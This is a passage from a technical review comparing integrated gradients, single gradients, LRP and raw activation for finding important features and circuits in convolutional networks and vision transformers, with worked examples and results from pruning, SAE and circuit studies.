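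The paper describes these as accuracies without fine-tuning, but it also gives 77.20 and 85.38 as results after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, so the absolute numbers are hard to interpret. In a separate test with fine-tuning, the method removed 50.8% of an ImageNet ResNet-50's parameters and reduced its accuracy only from 76.15% to 76.05%.

Other pruning research supports using gradients without integrating them along a path. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) compared several criteria with the measured effect of removing neurons from a ResNet-18, and gradient-based scores correlated best. *RePr* (2018) cites an earlier correlation of 0.73 between gradient times activation and the effect of removing filters, and found similar values early in training. However, it warns that a low gradient in a fully trained network doesn't necessarily mean that the weights are unimportant,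 which is the saturation problem that integrated gradients is meant to solve.

Accuracy after retraining is much weaker evidence about which features were important to the original network, because the remaining neurons can learn to replace the missing ones. *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (2024) found a correlation of only 0.046 between the gradient-based scores of the removed parameters and the network's accuracy after retraining, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The correlation for the size of the weights was −0.006.

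### Tests on newer networks

The direct comparisons with activation on GoogLeNet and VGG16 used 100 photographs in one experiment and 25 groups of same-label images in the others. Both networks date from 2014, and newer ones have shortcut connections and other components that could change the result.

*Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) ran deletion and insertion tests on the channels of four convolutional networks. UNet and DeepLabV3+ label every pixel of an image, while YOLOv5 and YOLOv6 draw boxes around objects. The tests measured how far the output fell or rose for 100 random predictions, and the results were averaged over various layers.

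Each cell gives the deletion score followed by the insertion score, and higher is better for both. LRP-γ and LRP-ε are two versions of LRP.

| Ranking | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 2.91 / 3.63 | 2.11 / 2.36 | 1.43 / 2.09 | 1.00 / 1.35 |
| Maximum activation | 3.03 / 3.72 | 2.10 / 2.36 | 1.46 / 2.15 | 0.83 / 1.15 |
| Gradient | 4.81 / 5.65 | 3.66 / 3.77 | 1.81 / 2.38 | 1.09 / 1.19 |
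| LRP-γ | 4.90 / 5.54 | 2.78 / 2.75 | 2.02 / 2.60 | 1.34 / 1.72 |
| LRP-ε | 4.32 / 5.18 | 3.24 / 3.27 | 2.39 / 2.78 | 1.45 / 1.37 |

Both versions of LRP beat activation on both tests for every network. The gradient did too, except on YOLOv6, where mean activation had the better insertion score (1.35 against 1.19). Features were ranked within each layer, so differences in scale between layers can't explain the result.

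These images often contain several objects, which puts activation at a particular disadvantage. When the task is to explain why the network detected a horse, the most active channels may respond to its rider. Attribution's advantage could be smaller on photographs of a single object.

Activation rankings had the advantage of varying less between images of the same class, but they spread importance over many more channels. In UNet, 22% of the channels accounted for 80% of the LRP-γ scores, while it took 61% to account for 80% of the maximum activations. Attribution would therefore leave far fewer important channels to inspect by hand.

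Dreyer and colleagues didn't test integrated gradients. *NeurFlow* (2025) compared it with other attribution methods for ranking neurons, but not with raw activation. Integrated gradients gave higher correlations than LRP, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, and about the same as Gradient SHAP, a related method.

Melander and colleagues come closest to repeating the GoogLeNet experiments on a larger scale. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the integrated gradients attributions of ResNet-50's channels across 50,000 images, and another on the channels' activations, to find groups of channels that tend to act together. For each class, they chose the group that correlated best with it and removed either the group's main channels or all the other channels.

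The groups based on attributions worked better in both tests. Removing their channels destroyed the network's ability to recognise the class sooner than removing channels from the activation groups. For "black widow", removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class, with little effect on other classes. The method became much more effective between the sixth and seventh of the network's 16 blocks, perhaps because earlier channels respond to edges and textures that many classes share.

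Melander and colleagues also chose the activation groups by their correlation with the class, which answers the objection that activation rankings ignore the label. Attribution still did better. They formed the attribution groups using only positive attributions, so part of the advantage probably comes from leaving out channels that lower the score, which a single gradient can identify but activation can't.

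The experiment compares groups found by autoencoders, so it doesn't measure how well a simple ranking of channels would do. Measuring how much attribution improves on activation would require ranking the channels within each layer of a modern network by integrated gradients, gradient times activation, raw activation, and activation relative to other classes, then removing the same number of channels according to each ranking. The existing results make it very likely that raw activation would come last, but activation relative to other classes might do much better.

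## Does it find important features better than raw activation in vision transformers?

In vision transformers, as in convolutional networks, attribution has done better than raw activation at finding the features a prediction depends on. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that remove SAE latents from CLIP. Others score patches instead of latents, or use a single gradient instead of integrated gradients.

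### Removing latents from CLIP

Dreyer and colleagues trained their SAE on CLIP's class token after the last transformer block. Only a few operations separate this vector from the output. CLIP normalises it, multiplies it by a matrix to get an image vector, and computes the cosine similarity between the image vector and a text vector. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

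The tests used CLIP ViT-L/14 and 50 images from each of 100 ImageNet classes, with the class name as the text. There were two deletion tests and one insertion test:

- Deletion by image ranks the latents separately for each image, sets the top ten to zero one after another, and tracks the similarity.
- Deletion by class does the same with one ranking per class, based on average scores over its 50 images.
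- Insertion starts with every latent at zero and restores the latents in order of their scores for the image.

Integrated gradients used ten steps. The control was a random order of the active latents, which is stricter than a random order of all 30,000 because most of those are zero. Dreyer and colleagues call the activation ranking "Energy".

The table gives the area under each curve, with a slash separating the results of the two deletion tests. The Logit Lens measures only how well a latent's direction matches the text.

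| Ranking | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 16.85 / 17.74 | 23.14 |
| Logit Lens | 20.02 / 20.02 | 29.22 |
| Activation | 21.47 / 19.20 | 19.55 |
| Random order | 25.74 / 25.33 | 9.96 |

Integrated gradients beat activation on all three tests, with standard errors of only about 0.01. But activation was also much better than random order, achieving 48% of integrated gradients' improvement over random order on one deletion test, 81% on the other and 73% on insertion. Ranking CLIP's latents by activation will find many of the important ones, along with some irrelevant or harmful ones.

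In deletion tests, integrated gradients and gradient times activation performed almost equally well. Integrated gradients tended to do better when more latents were removed, but with ten steps it takes about ten times as much computation. In insertion tests, it did worse than the Logit Lens, and Dreyer and colleagues report that gradient times activation restored the output fastest. They suggest that a latent's alignment with the text matters more than its strength when few latents have been inserted.

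### How an active latent can lower the match

In ViT-L/14 and the larger ViT-H/14, the activation ranking gave odd results at the first removal or insertion. Dreyer and colleagues take this as a sign that some highly active latents contribute nothing to the output or even work against it.

Their formula for gradient times activation shows how this can happen. If the normalisation step has a negligible constant term, the score of a latent is a positive scale factor multiplied by

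*a* × (cos(*v*, *t*) − *y* × cos(*v*, *x*))

Here *a* is the latent's activation, *v* is its direction after the final operations, *t* is the text vector, *x* is the image vector and *y* is the current similarity between *x* and *t*. A latent raises the similarity only if its alignment with the text is greater than *y* times its alignment with the image.

Take the St Bernard on the lawn again, and suppose *y* = 0.25. A grass latent has an activation of 6, an alignment of 0.6 with the image and 0.05 with the text "St Bernard". A jowl latent has an activation of 2 and alignments of 0.4 and 0.3. If the scale factor is the same for both, the scores are:

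- Grass: 6 × (0.05 − 0.25 × 0.6) = −0.6
- Jowls: 2 × (0.3 − 0.25 × 0.4) = 0.4

The grass latent is three times as active, but it turns the image vector away from the text, so a small decrease in its activation would improve the match.

Negative scores have to be common in this setting. Multiplying the whole activation vector by a constant doesn't change the direction of the image vector, so the output stays the same. The scores of all the latents, the SAE's constant term and its reconstruction error therefore sum to zero, with the negative scores balancing the positive ones. Ranking latents by activation can't separate those with positive scores from those with negative scores.

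### How far the CLIP result reaches

Attribution is probably easy at the last layer, because no self-attention follows it and a latent affects the output through a short and fairly smooth computation. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of layer may miss what happens earlier in the network. As in the tests on GoogLeNet and VGG16, the activation ranking also doesn't use the label, and activation relative to other classes might have done better.

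Even attribution needs reference images of a class to find the latents that matter for that class. When Dreyer and colleagues averaged the scores over 500 random images instead of images of the class, every ranking that uses reference images got much worse at deletion, and the Logit Lens, which needs no images, did best.

Dreyer and colleagues also used attribution to look for a shortcut in a medical classifier. They trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma from the image vectors of WhyLesion-CLIP, a model for skin lesions. Two of the most influential latents for the "non-melanoma" class responded to red or pink backgrounds. When they made images redder, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The classifier was evidently using redness as a sign that a lesion was not melanoma.

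They then trained a second classifier on image vectors with random amounts of the red direction added. Reddening the images lowered this classifier's accuracy on melanomas by about 5 percentage points instead of 21. They scored the latents by gradient times activation and did not compare them with the most active latents, which might also have included the red ones. But the experiment changes the image rather than the latents, so it avoids the objection that zeroing latents creates unnatural activation vectors.

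### Activation, gradient or both

*Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Šula, 2026), a TU Wien thesis, compares activation with a single gradient as a way of scoring patches. It starts from TransMM, which multiplies a transformer's attention weights by their gradients and combines the results across layers into a map of the image. Šula adjusts the map by giving each patch a multiplier, above 1 if the SAE latents on that patch score higher than on a typical patch and below 1 if they score lower.

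One version of the score sums the latents' activations, another sums their gradients, and the third sums the products of each activation and its gradient. Šula tested them on chest X-rays, endoscopy images and ImageNet photographs. The main measure, SaCo, groups patches by score and measures whether altering higher-scoring groups, one group at a time, has larger effects. It ranges from −1 to 1.

On the validation images, adding up activations raised SaCo by 2–6% in most layers. The combined score raised it by 4% for X-rays, 16% for endoscopy and 24% for ImageNet in the best single layer. The combined score is clearly better than activation for endoscopy and ImageNet but not for X-rays, at least on this measure. Gradients alone were more useful on SaCo, where they beat the combined score for endoscopy, than on the other two measures, where they mostly did no better than unmodified TransMM.

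Šula took only the combined score to the test images, using three layers together. As a control, the thesis includes a version with the SAE's dictionary vectors shuffled, so that each latent has the wrong direction. These are the SaCo results:

| Images | TransMM | Combined score | Shuffled dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.459 | 0.507 | 0.434 |
| Endoscopy | 0.504 | 0.656 | 0.567 |
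| ImageNet | 0.250 | 0.337 | 0.242 |

Šula concludes that the improvement depends on the meaning of the latents, because shuffling removes most or all of it. This doesn't follow. Let *g* be the gradient for a patch's activation vector. Each latent scores *a*ₖ × (*v*ₖ · *g*), so the total over the latents is

Σₖ *a*ₖ(*v*ₖ · *g*) = (Σₖ *a*ₖ*v*ₖ) · *g*

The sum in brackets on the right is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation vector, apart from a constant. If the reconstruction is good, the total nearly equals gradient times activation for the original neurons, however the SAE divides the vector into latents. Shuffling the dictionary ruins the reconstruction, so it would worsen the score even if the latents were meaningless. A better control would be to calculate gradient times activation without an SAE.

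The same algebra may explain why the gradient-only score is weak. Adding up the gradients of all 49,152 latents, nearly all of them inactive, amounts to comparing *g* with the sum of every dictionary vector. That sum is the same direction for every image, and there is no reason to expect it to be informative.

Šula's experiments support combining activations with gradients rather than using activations alone. They don't test which individual latents matter, because each score is a total for a patch.

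### Removing latents from models that answer questions

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, found a much larger gap between their method and ranking by activation when they removed latents from versions of Qwen and Gemma that answer questions about images. On GQA, a set of questions about photographs, removing the 256 latents ranked highest by their method changed 38.3% of Gemma's answers, compared with 8.3% when the 256 latents were ranked by activation. Removing the latents chosen by their method also changed more answers on the other datasets and in Qwen.

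Their method first estimates how much a training example influenced the model's loss on the question. It then calculates how this influence would change if a latent on the training example became weaker, and multiplies the gradient by the latent's activation. This isn't integrated gradients, and it doesn't start from the score of an answer.

The result is further evidence against using raw activation to find important features, but it isn't specific to vision. The SAE's latents cover both words and image patches, so some of those that changed the answers may have represented the wording of the question. Activation is also an especially weak baseline when a question concerns one object among several, as it was in the tests on object detectors.

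### Where a latent is active and what activates it

Han and colleagues tested whether attribution can find what activates a latent, even when the cause is in a different part of the image from the activation, as with the despair latent that activates on the patch of floor.

Self-attention produces such mismatches because each patch's new vector includes a weighted average of information from all the patches, and the weights can be larger for distant ones. Suppose the patch showing spilled pills contributes 10 units in the "despair" direction and the floor patch contributes none. If the floor patch's weight on the pills is 0.9, and the pill patch's weights are 0.3 on itself and 0.7 on the floor, the latent's activation is 9 on the floor and 3 on the pills.

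If the attention weights stay the same, blanking out the floor leaves the activation there at 9, and blanking out the pills reduces it to 0. Attribution traces back through the weights from the floor to the pills and assigns the activation to the pills. In a real transformer, the weights also depend on what is in the patches, so a patch can matter by directing attention without supplying any of the information. Convolutional networks also mix positions, but each layer combines only nearby ones, whereas a single attention layer can move information across the whole image.

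Han and colleagues tested their Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE) method on CLIP ViT-L/14, with a separate SAE for each layer. They started from a blank image, added patches in order of importance, and measured how quickly an SAE latent's activation recovered. Ranking patches by attribution worked much better than ranking them by activation, and it helped a little even for latents that were active in the expected place.

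AttnLRP, a version of LRP with special rules for attention, ranked features best. It beat integrated gradients, the plain gradient and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by masking parts of the input. This is evidence that attribution works better than activation, but not that integrated gradients is the best attribution method.

The maps also changed how Han and colleagues described some latents. One that seemed to respond to an open mouth also needed eyes and a nose, so they called it "roaring face". Before the ninth layer, activation and cause differed only for latents active on the class token, which has no location in the image. In later layers, the mismatches mostly involved abstract or composite ideas, such as "knight in armour" and "three".

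The figure of about 14% for layer 22 depends partly on the accuracy of the attribution maps, because a latent was counted as a mismatch when its most active patches were inconsistent with its map. Like other methods that attribute a feature to parts of the image, CaFE does not determine whether the feature matters to the label.

### When one latent switches others on and off

Attributions between latents are less stable than attributions from latents to an output. Many SAEs, including the one that Dreyer and colleagues trained on CLIP, compute a score for every latent and keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones. A latent just below the cutoff has an activation of zero, but a small change elsewhere can lift it over the cutoff and make its activation jump.

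Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested five pairs of SAEs on neighbouring layers of Pythia, a family of language models. Setting one latent to zero changed which latents the next SAE selected in 74–89% of cases. When the selection changed, the latents that entered or left it accounted for most of the change in the next layer's activations.

The usual gradient attribution ignores the cutoff and assumes the same latents stay selected. On one pair of SAEs, its median error was 0.739, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. Li reduced this to 0.121 by using the gradient to predict the new scores and then reselecting the highest.

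Integrated gradients has a related problem because it misses the jump in activation when the SAE selects a latent. Suppose a latent's score rises steadily from 0 to 5 along the path, and the SAE selects the latent when its score passes 4. Its activation stays at 0 for the first four fifths of the path, jumps to 4, and then rises to 5. The gradient is 0 before the jump and 1 per unit of score afterwards, so the integral is 1 instead of 5 and completeness fails.

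One solution is to apply integrated gradients to the scores before selection. Li found that this greatly reduced the method's errors too. With only five gradient computations for each removed latent, the method predicted the next layer's activations almost exactly on the SAEs Li trained.

However, better predictions of the latents didn't lead to better predictions of the model's output. Li tested this on a task where the model chooses the verb form that agrees with the subject. The usual method predicted the change in output with an average error of 0.146. Selecting again raised the error to 0.285, worse than predicting no change (0.237). When latents cross the cutoff, the SAE's reconstruction error changes in a way that cancels much of their apparent effect, and Li's test left that change out.

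None of this undermines the removal tests on CLIP, because they used only one SAE, with no second selection between its latents and the output. This matters more when researchers use attribution to trace how latents in one layer activate latents in the next.

Retraining the SAE can also change the results. Li trained several SAEs on the same layers from different random starts, then tried to express the connections between latents in one pair of SAEs using the latents in another pair. This reproduced 85% of the connections, measured by squared size, using all of the second pair's latents, but only 47% using its selected latents. Most of the loss came from latents just below the cutoff. An SAE for a vision transformer could well have this problem if its latents are selected in the same way, so it would be sensible to check a list of important latents on a second SAE.

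*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It uses 100 pairs of texts that differ by one small edit, so the researchers know which latents should stand out. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, integrated gradients scored 0.792 when the edit inserted something but only 0.509 when it removed something. The weights of a linear probe did no better, at 0.610 and 0.503. Attribution over latents can evidently fail even on simple edits, though the test used text rather than images and didn't include raw activation.

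### What activation is still good for

Activation remains the natural starting point for describing what a latent encodes. Dreyer and colleagues collected the images that activated each latent most and chose the text label that best matched them. The visual similarity among these images had a correlation of 0.75 with the strength of the latent's activation on its top 20 images, so strongly active latents tend to be easier to interpret.

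In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) use only activations to estimate whether a latent stands for a single thing. They find the images that activate the latent and compare which other latents are active on each. If a latent responds to bird wings, for example, latents for beaks and feathers will often be active too.

The score is the average overlap between pairs of images. Suppose the latents for wings, beak, feathers and sky are active on one image, and those for wings, beak, feathers and water on another. The images share three of the five latents active across the pair, so the overlap is 0.6. A latent that responds to both boats and food would have a lower average, because its images have less in common.

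For SAEs trained on DINOv3, which was itself trained only on images, the scores agreed well with an older measure that uses a separate network to compare the images, with correlations above 0.75 in 16 of 18 settings. The DINOv3 model was a convolutional network, but the scores require only the latents' activations, so they work for transformers too. Agreement varied more on CLIP. Filus and Pokuciński attribute this to the older measure, because CLIP gives even unrelated images fairly similar vectors, which inflates their apparent similarity.

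Activation is also useful for screening when there is no particular output to explain. This is common with CLIP, because a user can compare an image with any text. Dreyer and colleagues used activation to look for unexpected concepts. They selected latents that had an average activation above 3 on their top 20 images and did not closely match any class name in a large version of ImageNet. These included latents for clip art, scenes from video games, watermarks, image captions and car logos.

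A ranking for one label would probably have missed most of these. But explaining a label still requires attribution or ablation to show whether the label depends on the latents found by screening. To remove the latents most relevant to a class, Filus and Pokuciński also switched from activation to ranking latents by their weights in a linear classifier.

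## Is integrating along a path better than a single gradient?

Integrated gradients with ten steps needs ten gradient computations, while gradient times activation needs one. The extra computation can help only if the gradient changes along the path, which depends on what lies between the features and the output. Results on hidden features so far give little support for integrating. The single gradient predicted the effects of ablating GoogLeNet's filters better than conductance did, with a correlation of 0.92 against 0.79, and the two methods nearly tied in deletion tests on CLIP's latents.

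### When the two methods must agree

Many convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, compute each logit as a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer, plus a constant. Gradient times activation and integrated gradients with a zero baseline therefore give each of these activations the same score, the activation times its weight, as in the linear model of pixels.

Fel and colleagues prove that this score is the best possible on three tests. Their features are concepts, which they find by rewriting a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions. This resembles what an SAE does, but they use an older technique called non-negative matrix factorisation. If *u*ᵢ is the amount of concept *i* in an image and each unit of it adds *w*ᵢ to the logit, then

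*y* = Σᵢ *u*ᵢ*w*ᵢ + *b*

Two of the tests apply deletion and insertion to concepts. The third, μFidelity, removes random, equal-sized sets of concepts and measures how well the drop in the logit correlates with the sum of the removed concepts' scores.

Take the St Bernard on the lawn again, where 8 units of grass with a weight of 0.1 contribute 0.8 and 2 units of jowls with a weight of 3 contribute 6. Add 0.5 units of tongue with a weight of 4, which contribute 2. If *b* = 0, the insertion test gives these logits:

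| Ranking | One concept | Two concepts | Three concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount times weight | 6 | 8 | 8.8 |
| Weight alone | 2 | 8 | 8.8 |
| Amount alone | 0.8 | 6.8 | 8.8 |

In the proof, the logit after inserting *n* concepts is *b* plus their contributions, so the best *n* concepts are the *n* with the largest contributions. The best set of three therefore contains the best set of two, and one ranking is optimal at every point on the curve. The same argument works for deletion. For μFidelity, the fall in the logit equals the sum of the removed contributions, so the correlation between the two is 1.

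Occlusion is also optimal, because it measures each concept's contribution directly. RISE scores a concept by the average logit when that concept is fully present and the others are randomly dimmed. In the example, this gives 7.4 for jowls, 5.4 for tongue and 4.8 for grass, which is the right order. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient both reduce to the weight alone, so neither is guaranteed to be optimal. VarGrad, which scores features by how much their gradients vary under noise, gives every concept a score of zero.

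The paper's appendix gives integrated gradients half the value of gradient times input here. This must be a slip, because the scores would then sum to half the change in the logit. It doesn't affect the theorems, since halving every score changes neither the ranking nor the correlation.

Fel and colleagues then used integrated gradients in this layer to group images by the concept that mattered most for their classification, though a single gradient would have produced the same groups. For "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of images. A pile of round, yellow objects was a less reliable cue, and the network was right only 40% of the time when this was the top concept.

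The theorems apply only to logits and only to the layer that the readout multiplies. Fel and colleagues tested eight scoring methods in earlier layers of ResNet-50 on ten ImageNet classes, using 30 steps for integrated gradients. On average, scores became more faithful towards the end of the network on all three tests. This trend doesn't isolate the effect of non-linear layers, because the concepts described the activations better towards the end too. The average over eight methods also doesn't show whether integrating helped in the earlier layers.

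### Attention and normalisation

Saturation is the clearest reason to integrate, and attention can cause it. Suppose a patch can draw information from two other patches, *A* and *B*, and only *A* carries evidence for the label. If *A*'s matching score exceeds *B*'s by *s*, self-attention gives *A* a weight of 1/(1 + *e*^(−*s*)). This weight is 0.5 when *s* = 0 and about 0.993 when *s* = 5, so a difference of 5 in the scores raises it by about 0.493.

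At *s* = 5 the weight is almost flat, with a gradient of only 0.0066. Multiplying the gradient by 5 gives a score of 0.033, while integrating it from 0 to 5 gives the true change of 0.493, about fifteen times as large. A single gradient can therefore badly underestimate a feature that strongly directs attention.

Normalisation layers cause a different problem, which integration from zero does not solve. These layers rescale the activation vector to a standard size. Take the simplified output

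*y* = *h*₁/√(*h*₁² + *h*₂²)

with activations (3, 4), so that *y* = 0.6. On the straight line from zero, both activations grow in proportion and the rescaling cancels their growth. The output is therefore 0.6 everywhere except at zero itself. The gradient at fraction α of the path is 1/α times the gradient at the end, so it has the same direction but grows without limit near the baseline.

Integrating over evenly spaced steps then just multiplies every gradient-times-activation score by the same number. With ten steps and the gradient evaluated at the end of each, that number is about 2.93.

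| Method | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.38 | −0.38 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps from zero | 1.12 | −1.12 | 0 |
| Gradient with the denominator held fixed | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Fall in output when the unit is set to zero | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.20 |

Real normalisation layers add a tiny constant to the denominator, so the output does start from zero and the exact integral is finite. But almost all the change happens very close to the baseline, and ten steps will miss it. Using more steps mostly increases the multiplier without changing the ranking. A mean baseline usually avoids the problem because the path no longer passes through zero.

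This may help explain why the two methods nearly tied on CLIP, where a normalisation step directly follows the layer that Dreyer and colleagues studied. The rankings could still differ, because an SAE also has a constant term and a reconstruction error. If these are kept when the latents are set to zero, the path starts from a vector other than zero.

Features further from the output affect it through more layers of attention and normalisation, so the gradient at the image is more likely to be unrepresentative. That makes integration more likely to matter in early layers, but it also means the path can pass through more states that no photograph would produce.

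### A case where the path made no visible difference

In *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization*, Lappe, Bognár and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches as ways to trace hidden features back to pixels. They wanted to know why macaque neurons that respond mainly to bodies also respond to some objects. They predicted each neuron's response from the features of a ResNet-50, then mapped the features that an object shared with a picture of a monkey's body.

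Their main maps used the plain gradient of each feature with respect to the pixels. When they replaced it with the gradient averaged along a path from an image of zeros, the maps were "almost indistinguishable".

Several details of the method make agreement likely. Lappe and colleagues left out the multiplication by pixel values because it tends to make a map resemble the photograph. They smoothed the gradients, which removes some of the noise that distinguishes one method from another, and rescaled each feature's gradient to the same length. They also used an adversarially trained network, which is less sensitive to tiny changes in the image, so its gradients probably varied less along the path than an ordinary network's would.

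The comparison was visual and concerned where a feature comes from, not how much it affects an output. It suggests that extra integration steps may not improve smoothed maps of a robust convolutional network, but it provides little evidence about ranking latents in a transformer.

### Scoring connections in vision transformers

The strongest evidence for integration in vision comes from work that scores connections between components by edge attribution patching. On images, the method works as follows:

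1. Run the network on the original image and on an edited copy without the object.
2. For each earlier component *u*, such as an attention head, record the difference between what it adds to the network's running vectors on the two images.
3. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to the input of each later component *v*.
4. Multiply the difference from *u* by the gradient at *v*, entry by entry, and add up the products.

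Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every connection. The integrated gradients version averages the gradients at several points between the edited and original inputs instead of using a single gradient.

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) used both versions to find circuits for individual classes in two vision transformers, OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and a ViT-B trained on ImageNet. For the edited images, they used a dataset whose creators had replaced the object with plausible background. They then measured accuracy on the class when only the circuit's connections carried information from the original image and the rest carried information from the edited one.

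Integrated gradients consistently found better circuits than a single gradient. On ViT-B, the single gradient did little better than choosing connections at random. Three integration steps worked almost as well as five or ten.

Both versions performed clearly worse than Vi-CD, the method Żukowska and colleagues propose. Vi-CD tests one connection at a time by replacing its information with information from the edited image, and removes the connection if the target logit barely changes. It then tests the next connection in the reduced network. On ViT-B, Vi-CD achieved near-perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of the connections. Its circuits were about a tenth the size of equally accurate ones from integrated gradients.

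This advantage depends on what we want from a circuit. For example, if two redundant connections have a combined effect of min(*h*₁ + *h*₂, 1), with *h*₁ and *h*₂ both equal to 1, removing either one alone changes nothing, and the gradient for each is zero. Integrated gradients gives each a score of 0.5. Vi-CD would discard the connection it tests first and keep the other, because the second is essential once the first is removed.

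One of the two connections is enough to perform the task, so Vi-CD gives the smallest circuit. But someone listing everything the network uses would want both. Such redundancy seems common. Circuits that Vi-CD found for the same class from different images typically shared only 60–80% of their combined connections, which Żukowska and colleagues attribute to several overlapping circuits that can do the same job.

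Vi-CD also needs much more computation because it tests every connection at least once. A ViT-B, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, still has roughly 2,000 connections after Żukowska and colleagues merge the inputs of the heads in each layer. Integrated gradients with three steps needs only a few passes for all of them.

The circuits do seem to reflect how the network works. Żukowska and colleagues found circuits for typographic attacks, where words written on a picture make CLIP misclassify it, and suppressed the direction associated with the text along the circuits' connections. The success rate of attacks with large text fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Suppressing random connections didn't have this effect. They didn't try the same defence with circuits from integrated gradients, which might also have worked.

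### Correcting the gradient

Another approach keeps a single gradient but changes how it passes through the layers that distort it. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies this to SAE latents in every layer of three vision transformers. It uses LibraGrad, which removes or rescales parts of the backward pass in layers such as attention and normalisation. In the SAE's own normalisation step, for example, the researchers treat the standard deviation as a constant, as in the third row of the table for *h*₁ and *h*₂. With all the corrections, the features' scores and the contributions of the network's constants sum exactly to the output.

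To build a circuit for an image, the researchers start at the last layer and select the latents with the largest effects on the class score. They then move back one layer at a time, selecting the latents most strongly connected to those already chosen. They score each connection by multiplying three quantities: the earlier latent's difference from its median, the earlier latent's gradient effect on the later latent, and the later latent's gradient effect on the class score.

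They tested the circuits on 1,500 ImageNet images by setting everything outside the circuit to its median. Faithfulness is the share of the class score that the circuit recovers, averaged over a range of circuit sizes. These are the results in per cent:

| Circuit | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random latents | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Latents, plain gradient | 74.2 | 64.1 | 52.2 |
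| Latents, corrected gradient | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| Neurons, plain gradient | 26.3 | 26.7 | 30.2 |
| Neurons, corrected gradient | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |

The correction made the latent circuits 1.3 to 1.6 times as faithful, with the largest gain on CLIP. For neurons, the plain gradient was hardly better than random selection, which scored about 25%. The correction more than doubled faithfulness on the supervised transformer but barely helped on CLIP.

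Gradient errors are therefore a serious problem in vision transformers, and a single corrected gradient can fix much of the problem. The experiment doesn't include integrated gradients, so we can't tell whether averaging along a path would have worked as well. In CaFE, the related method AttnLRP beat integrated gradients at finding the patches that activate a latent.

The researchers also used these circuits to look for misleading cues in seven ImageNet classes. For "freight car" they found a latent for graffiti, and for "fireboat" they found one for jets of water, which the integrated gradients map in TensorFlow's tutorial had also highlighted. They chose one latent per class by hand and switched it off. This made the network better at telling pictures of the actual object from pictures with only the misleading cue. Its score on this task rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance, while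 overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points.

Correcting the gradients makes the scores add up, but only by ignoring how active features suppress others through normalisation. In the example with activations of 3 and 4, holding the denominator fixed gives *h*₁ exactly the right score but gives *h*₂ zero, although removing *h*₂ would raise the output by 0.4. The ordinary gradient comes close to the right score for *h*₂.

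### Outside evidence from language models

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared integrated gradients with a rule of this kind, called RelP, on Llama 3.1. RelP treats attention weights and the denominators of normalisation layers as constants, along with the gate in each activation function, which is the factor that scales the neuron's input. Where two activations are multiplied, it halves the gradient for each.

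Some of these rules give the same result as integration without any extra steps. For a product *h*₁*h*₂ with a zero baseline, integrated gradients splits the output equally between the two, and so does halving the gradients. But the scores from these rules depend on how the network performs the calculation. In the earlier example of *x*₁*x*₂² at (1, 2), halving gives scores of 2 and 2 if the network first squares *x*₂ and then multiplies by *x*₁. If it multiplies *x*₁ by *x*₂ and then by *x*₂ again, the scores are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives 4/3 and 8/3 either way.

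On subject-verb agreement tasks, RelP found better circuits than integrated gradients in almost all settings, using one backward pass instead of ten. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly. For SAE latents, RelP was only slightly better than integrated gradients when the SAEs were trained on MLP outputs, and no better when they were trained on the residual stream.

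Learned masks select a set of features instead of scoring each one separately. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes a method that trains an adjustable switch for each SAE latent, gradually pushing each switch towards fully on or fully off. The training rewards small circuits whose output matches the full model's. Because the method adjusts all the switches together, it can account for latents that only work in combination.

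The masks needed fewer latents than integrated gradients did to reach the same performance on every task tried. Circuits from integrated gradients recovered less than half of the model's performance on predicting whether a line of Python would fail because a dictionary lacked the requested key. The gap was smaller for subject–verb agreement.

The masks had an advantage because their training used the same measure as the test. When the researchers instead removed the circuits from the full model, integrated gradients did about as well as the masks, and sometimes slightly better. As with Vi-CD, finding a small sufficient set is a different task from finding everything the model relies on.

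### When extra steps are worth their cost

When features feed directly into a linear readout, extra integration steps are never worthwhile for explaining a logit with a zero baseline. If only a normalisation layer separates the features from the readout, integrating from a zero baseline is again hardly worth the extra computation, but integrating from a mean baseline is more likely to improve on a single gradient.

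In earlier layers, and especially in transformers, integrating over a few steps is worth trying. Three steps captured most of the benefit in experiments by Żukowska and colleagues, and Melander and colleagues found that ten steps took only about three times as long as a single gradient. A reasonable procedure is to score a sample of images with one gradient and again with three to ten steps. If the same features rank highest both times, the single gradient is enough for the remaining images. If they don't, ablating the features on which the rankings disagree will show which ranking to trust. For a vision transformer, the comparison should also include a corrected gradient, since it takes little more computation than an ordinary one.

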